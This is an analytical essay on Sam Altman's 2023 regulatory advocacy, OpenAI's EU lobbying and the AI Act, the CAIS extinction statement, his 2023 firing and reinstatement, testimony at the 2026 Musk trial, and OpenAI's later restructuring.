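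An AI agency would also face different politics. The treaty that makes IAEA inspections compulsory for most countries exempts the five that had the bomb by 1967, which is partly why those five supported it. An AI agency would have to inspect the countries leading in AI, above all the United States and China. Even with the great powers' support, the treaty took effect 25 years after Hiroshima, while OpenAI's post allowed for perhaps ten years. Quartz noted that North Korea joined the IAEA in 1974 and left in 1994, and that the IAEA complained in 2019 that budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology made it hard to keep up with inspections.

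The proposal would still have some use, because inspectors who could see only the largest training runs would see the ones most likely to produce a superintelligence first. But it is hard to reconcile with the post's argument against halting development. The three wrote that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Their own agency would need to find, and be able to restrain, every large effort in the world. An agency that could do that could enforce a ban for about as long as it could enforce safety standards, and it would fail at both once powerful models became cheap to train. Their stronger reason for going ahead was the benefit they expected, which involves a judgement about whether the risk is worth taking.

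### Abu Dhabi and Beijing

Altman took the idea of an international agency to Abu Dhabi on 6 June. "We face serious risk. We face existential risk," he said, according to an Associated Press report carried by Euronews, *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency* (2023). He cited the IAEA as an example of the world agreeing to put guard rails around a very dangerous technology. He admitted that the message was delicate because AI was "not that dangerous today but it can get dangerous fast". The National (2023) reported that at the same event he repeated his Senate line about tools and creatures and said it would be a mistake to take humans out of the loop.

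Altman hoped the region would play a central role in global discussions about safe AI. His hosts were receptive, as the Emirati minister for AI had called for nuclear-style oversight a month earlier. But the country was an odd choice for that role. The Associated Press noted that the state tightly controls speech, and that rights groups accuse it of using spyware against activists and journalists. One of the opening speakers promised that the Emirates would be "central to AI regulation globally". His company belonged to G42, an AI group tied to the country's national security adviser.

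OpenAI partnered with G42 that October. In May 2025, when no international inspectorate existed to monitor such a site, the two companies announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, with more than twenty times the power used by the training run described above.

Four days after Abu Dhabi, Altman spoke by video to a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that China's science ministry supports. He said the stakes for global cooperation had "never been higher" and that aligning advanced AI would take the best minds from around the world, including China's, according to The Star's *OpenAI’s CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines* (2023). The invitation mattered because an inspection agency without China could not inspect one of the two countries most able to build a superintelligence. Rivals can also share safety research more easily than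 they can agree to inspections, because publishing a method for keeping models under control does not require either side to open its data centres. But by 2025 Altman was telling the Senate that competition with China was a reason for lighter rules.

He also told the conference that OpenAI would open-source more of its models as part of its work on safety. The company's next language model that anyone could download came out in August 2025.

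### The European test

The European Union was already drafting a law, the AI Act, that would apply to products OpenAI was selling. The draft sorted AI systems by risk, banning a few uses, such as social scoring, and putting heavier duties on "high-risk" ones, such as recruitment tools and medical devices. Altman worried that it might treat GPT-4 as high-risk regardless of how people used it.

In London on 24 May, Altman said of the EU's draft AI law, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating" (Perrigo, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, 2023). He added that there were technical limits to what was possible, though he did not consider the law "inherently flawed". He also said the draft "would be over-regulating" but that he had heard the EU would pull it back (Reuters, in Daily Sabah's *ChatGPT maker’s threat to quit EU draws lawmaker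 backlash*, 2023). He had cancelled a visit to Brussels, where officials were drafting the law.

Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, accused Altman of attempting blackmail. Dragoș Tudorache, who was leading the European Parliament's work on the law, did not expect it to be weakened and invited Altman to voice his concerns. On 26 May Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans to leave. In Abu Dhabi he denied having made a threat. He said he had meant that if OpenAI could not comply with the law, it would not break it.

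Taken alone, the London sentence supports him, because a company that cannot meet a legal requirement has to withdraw. But he said it while the text could still be amended and while predicting that lawmakers would soften it, so they had good reason to hear it as pressure. A lawyer whom Reuters consulted thought the EU's market of nearly 500 million people was too important for OpenAI to abandon.

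Three weeks later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022, before it released ChatGPT. The company argued that GPT-3, the model behind its products at the time, was not a high-risk system "by itself", although people could put it to high-risk uses. It asked the EU to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk for producing text or images that people could mistake for human work, and to rely on labelling instead. It wanted to update models for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment. It also sought exemptions for modest uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to check.

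Some of this was sensible, because a rule that delays a safety fix helps nobody, and drafting a job description is not the same as deciding whom to hire. The argument about GPT-3 is harder to reconcile with Altman's testimony. Google and Microsoft were telling Brussels that the strictest duties should fall on whoever applied a model to a risky task, and OpenAI's paper took a similar position. IBM had argued for something close to this at the Senate hearing, whereas Altman had wanted licences for the models themselves.

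The version that Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Two campaign groups criticized OpenAI's paper. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, and Daniel Leufer of Access Now read the paper as a request to let the company regulate itself. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, that the law had changed a great deal since, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The documents do not prove that OpenAI caused the changes, because larger companies wanted them too. The paper was also written eight months before the tour, so OpenAI was not secretly lobbying against the speeches Altman was then giving. But in both 2022 and 2023 the company resisted strict duties on models it already sold, while Altman asked for such duties on models that nobody had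 built. These positions are compatible, and together they placed very little burden on OpenAI at the time.

### What the AI Act requires now

The EU agreed on the final text of the AI Act in December 2023, and the Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must also notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the serious risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

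Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. By that estimate, GPT-4 is above the EU's threshold, although Altman had told the Senate that it should not need a licence. The EU's rule is therefore wider than the one he proposed in Washington, but it is also weaker, because the Act lets developers release a model without prior approval.

OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, which sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's company xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter lists four dangers for developers to examine: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most of these match dangers Altman had named to the senators.

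Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require the developer to withdraw a model from the European market. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, but not the duties on general-purpose models. OpenAI did not leave the EU and has since opened offices in several member countries. However, the Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the market, so it largely doesn't apply to the unreleased systems behind the worst incidents of 2026.

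### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May, between the European and Middle Eastern legs of the tour, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement. It called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who did most to develop modern AI. CAIS's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

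Altman had rejected the March letter, which asked for a six-month pause, but this statement asked for no pause, law or spending. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose that he kept it short to unite people who disagreed about remedies, and that a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message. Fortune (2023) suggested that the lack of detail also attracted the executives, because it left their options open.

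Signing the statement therefore committed Altman to a view but not to any particular action. After publicly warning of extinction, he could hardly let another senator think that he was mainly worried about jobs. OpenAI made a specific commitment in July, when it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligence. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power.

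Many critics thought the warning was good for business. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) cited its columnist Brian Merchant's argument that "apocalyptic doomsaying" helped Altman's marketing by making the product sound powerful. It also quoted the writer Alex Kantrowitz, who found CAIS's funding opaque and wondered about a link to executives' calls for regulation. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the statement "self-serving hype" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

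Marketing might explain why executives signed the statement, but Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely, and many other signatories were professors with nothing to sell. Altman himself had written about the danger in 2015, years before OpenAI had a product. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan made a better objection in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that people using AI recklessly or maliciously would cause such harms well before a rogue system could, and that the industry leaders who signed were proposing rules that would "further cement their power". Those leaders could have favoured rules that suited their companies even if they sincerely feared extinction.

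Other critics said that the statement distracted from harms already happening, such as biased decisions and the use of stolen data. An essay in Undark pointed out that money and attention are finite, and that the signatories had chosen the word "priority". Hendrycks replied that attending only to present harms would be as reckless as ignoring them. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also argued for addressing both.

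The AI Act is some evidence that concern about extinction need not crowd out concern about present harms. After a year of headlines about extinction, European lawmakers added duties on systemic risk and kept the rules on hiring and credit in the same law. The Commission later proposed delaying the hiring and credit rules, but it did so to reduce the burden on business, not to make room for work on extinction risk.

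In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published another short statement, this one calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, but Altman did not.

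## The Hard Fork interview, the firing and return, and the interviews that followed

On 22 June 2023, less than a week after the tour ended, Altman spoke at a Bloomberg technology conference in San Francisco. When the interviewer asked whether the world should trust him, he said, "You shouldn't." He said nobody should trust any one person with AI, and that he had no shares with extra votes. "The board can fire me. I think that's important," he added, according to Fast Company's *Sam Altman*.

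Altman was offering the public a safeguard against the danger that OpenAI might be creating under his leadership: a nonprofit board that could fire him and had no duty to make investors rich. He also had a seat on that board. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, reported that he had initially taken no stake in the company so that most of the directors would be independent of it. In November the directors fired him, and five days later OpenAI agreed to take him back.

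### The last appearances before the firing

On 15 November Altman recorded an interview with Kevin Roose and Casey Newton for Hard Fork, the *New York Times* technology podcast. OpenAI fired him before the episode came out on 20 November.

He told them that AGI had become a "ridiculous and meaningless term". People do use the term for very different things, but at OpenAI it had legal force. The nonprofit board decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology covered only what came before that point. Altman had also told the Senate that the licences he proposed were for systems on the way to AGI. A term that vague is of little use in a contract or a statute, which makes his failure to specify the tests a model must pass more serious.

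Altman said OpenAI had originally planned to launch its chat interface together with GPT-4. It released the interface first, on an older model, because launching both at once would have been too big a change for the public. The decision was an example of iterative deployment, and it also bears on a later dispute about how much the board knew about the ChatGPT launch.

Altman thought current models were still weak at reasoning. Nine days before the interview, OpenAI had introduced customised versions of ChatGPT that could carry out simple actions, and he wanted to extend such abilities gradually. He warned against letting a very powerful agent loose on the internet. In March he had assured ABC that the model waits for an input, but that assurance would not apply to such an agent.

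The next day, at a summit of Asia-Pacific business leaders, Laurene Powell Jobs asked him how to regulate a technology that keeps changing. He answered that current models did not need heavy regulation, but that once a model could match the output of a whole company, then a country, then the world, "maybe we do want some collective global supervision of that" (Mollman, 2023, *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit*).

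This would have started regulation later than the plan he gave the Senate. He had told Senator Ossoff that a licence might depend on whether a model could help create novel biological agents, and a model could probably do that long before it could do the work of a company. Altman knew the message was awkward, and summed it up as "Trust us", this will get very powerful and scary, and "You've got to regulate it later". He also said he did not want to hand companies like OpenAI "regulatory capture". In June he had called the suggestion that OpenAI was seeking it "transparently, intellectually dishonest".

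### Five days in November

Three directors had left the board earlier in 2023, leaving six. Field (2026) reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that on 16 November, the day of the summit, four of them signed a document ending Altman's employment. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman.

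The board announced Altman's firing on Friday 17 November, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as its chairman, and he resigned from the company. "Sam and I are shocked and saddened by what the board did," he said in a statement quoted by O'Brien (2023) in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which had put about $13 billion into OpenAI, learned of the decision a minute before the public did, according to Fortune (2023).

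Some directors called Altman on Saturday morning about his return. The talks broke down on Sunday, and the board chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. Quartz reported that Altman later told Bloomberg he "got the most mad" at this point, because he felt the directors had deceived him. The board also held talks with Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever confirmed this at a trial in 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), though Toner has disputed his recollection that the other directors favoured the idea.

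Around midnight on Sunday, Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI unit. Microsoft offered to match the pay of anyone who followed them. On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

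Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but did not at first rejoin the board.

The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but they could not make the decision last, because the employees could leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. At the World Economic Forum in Davos two months later, Altman presented the employees' letter as a sacrifice, because a walkout "would have torched everyone's equity" (Pringle, 2024, *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’*). But Microsoft's offer limited what the employees stood to lose, and the firing had endangered a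 planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Either loyalty to Altman or concern for their own money would have led most of them to sign.

The directors made this worse by explaining so little. Murati had helped build the case against Altman, but she testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Toner in turn blamed Murati, saying she was waiting to see which way the wind blew when "she didn't realize that she was the wind", and would not tell her own team that her conversations with the directors had influenced the decision to fire Altman.

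Microsoft's role is harder to establish. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports Nadella's testimony that he never demanded Altman's return and was trying to keep OpenAI stable. But in text messages that became evidence at the trial, Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected a board line-up D'Angelo was trying to arrange. So Nadella may have had a say in who would supervise Altman next, even if he never demanded his return.

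### What Altman told interviewers

When The Verge asked Altman in late November why the board had fired him, he said he welcomed an independent review and had little else to say. When asked why the directors had lost trust in him, he referred the question to them. He also said that designing a good governance structure for such an important technology would take much longer than a week.

In December he spoke to the comedian Trevor Noah and to *TIME*, which had named him its chief executive of the year. In both interviews he talked far more about the shock of the firing than about its cause. He told *TIME* that the episode had been extremely painful for him but had left the company stronger. *Sam Altman says being fired as OpenAI CEO will help him* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he also said that month that being fired would help him "be better" when people blamed him for jobs lost to AI.

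At Davos in January, the interviewer reminded Altman of his remark about the board. "The board did that," he replied. He said he had been "super confused" but had accepted that "this is the structure", and had not thought of returning until directors called him the morning after the firing. He wanted to fill the board first and examine the structure later. He also complained that the old board had lacked accountability. When the questions about November continued, he asked whether people really wanted to spend their time on "the soap opera" instead of AGI.

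He gave a fuller answer to Lex Fridman in March 2024. He still did not say what the directors thought he had concealed, but he called them well-meaning on the whole and said that people under pressure make poor decisions. He said that a nonprofit's directors answer to hardly anyone but themselves, and that he would like OpenAI's to answer to the world as a whole, as far as that was practical. He took back part of the June claim, saying that the board had the legal power to fire him but that in practice it had not worked, which he called "its own kind of governance failure". He thought he could defend what had happened, but admitted that it was now harder to look Fridman in the eye and say that the board could just fire him.

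This candid answer also shows what was wrong with his complaint at Davos. In June the board was reassuring because its directors did not answer to anyone with money at stake. In November those directors lost to people who had a great deal of money at stake. Making directors accountable to the world would be an improvement, but Altman did not say how to do it.

### The evidence on why the board fired him

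OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. The firm had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. It concluded that trust had broken down between the old board and Altman. It found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticised the directors for moving too fast, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Altman rejoined the board the day the summary was published.

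OpenAI treated the matter as closed, but Toner gave her own account on a podcast that May. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it. Most of the detail now comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018 and now owns a competitor. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity he had funded. The trial began in April 2026 in Oakland, California, and several people who had worked with Altman testified under oath.

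Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about it. Zilis has children with Musk, so she is not a neutral witness, but her account matches Toner's. Taylor and Summers had answered this complaint in *The Economist* in 2024, writing that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

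Their reply explains why nobody thought to tell the board, and OpenAI did not expect the product to become so popular. But the reply fits badly with what Altman told Hard Fork, that OpenAI released a chat interface separately from GPT-4 for the public's sake. If the release mattered that much, it was worth mentioning to the directors.

Sutskever's evidence is the most damaging, but much of it was second-hand. At the independent directors' request, he wrote them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make" the directors' discussions "disappear", according to Marketing AI Institute. In a deposition in October 2025, he confirmed that he had wanted the board to fire Altman, but said that most of his screenshots had come from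 Murati, that he had not checked several of her claims with the people involved, and that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

Murati has since confirmed some of it under oath. She testified that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). A September 2022 document shows that she was complaining about his management more than a year before the firing. But chaotic management does not prove dishonesty, and she described her concerns as "completely management related".

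Musk's lawyers contended that Altman released a model called GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told colleagues that it did not need one, as Piedmont Exedra reported. Murati testified that Altman and another executive, Jason Kwon, had given her conflicting accounts, so to be safe she made sure the model went through OpenAI's internal safety board. Sutskever, who had put the episode in his memo, said in his deposition that he did not know whether the review had taken place. Altman had described this review process to senators when they asked him for specific tests.

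Altman has denied any dishonesty. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified in May 2026, and he put the conflict down partly to "misunderstandings". He called the firing an "incredible betrayal" and himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). The Mendocino Voice reported that when Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had accused Altman of lying to or misleading them, he said he disagreed with them. The same lawyer challenged his Senate answer about having no equity. In 2024, Altman had apologised for how he dealt with a director he had come to believe was harming OpenAI, saying he should have handled the situation with more grace. The director was evidently Toner, who had published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably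 with Anthropic.

On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to Fortune (2026). The jury did not decide who was telling the truth.

The witnesses' testimony is strong evidence that several of Altman's closest colleagues had stopped trusting what he told them. Two of the four later wanted him back, which counts against the idea that they were merely hostile. Whether he meant to deceive them remains disputed. WilmerHale found that the firing did not arise from safety concerns, but this does not rule out a connection to safety. Toner told the jury that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". Part-time directors learn about a model's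 dangers mainly from the people who run the company, so if they cannot believe the chief executive, they cannot supervise safety, even if no particular product has worried them yet.

### Who can dismiss him now

In September 2024 OpenAI was planning to become a for-profit company (Fortune, 2024). In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it said that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed the restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

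The directors of OpenAI Group can dismiss Altman. The Foundation appoints those directors and can replace them at any time, so it has the formal power to force him out even if the Group's directors want to keep him. But when the restructuring took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the Group's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety and security committee, which can stop the release of a model. The attorneys general required directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests when deciding safety questions.

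These are real powers, and a more experienced board might use them better than the old one did. But Rosie Campbell, a former employee who worked on safety, testified that she had worried in 2023 that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. The restructuring also did nothing to stop employees from threatening to leave, which is what defeated the board in 2023. The company was valued at $852 billion at the time of the trial, so employees and investors have far more to lose if a dismissal goes badly.

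The profit cap is gone, and with it the nonprofit's claim to everything above the cap. All the owners now hold ordinary shares, with no upper limit on what they can earn. OpenAI never published the total that the caps allowed, but a made-up figure shows the difference. Suppose it was $1 trillion. If the company earned $800 billion for its owners over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have got almost nothing under the old rules, whereas a 26% stake would bring it $208 billion. If the company earned $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have got $4 trillion under the old rules and would get $1.3 trillion under the new ones. (The Foundation also has the right to extra shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold in 15 years.)

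So the Foundation is better off unless OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, as its founders thought AGI might make it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, said the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. A lawyer for Microsoft answered that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford.

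Altman told employees in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when it looked like one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many great AGI companies. But he already expected many AGIs in March 2023, when he offered Fridman the cap as a reason to trust OpenAI.
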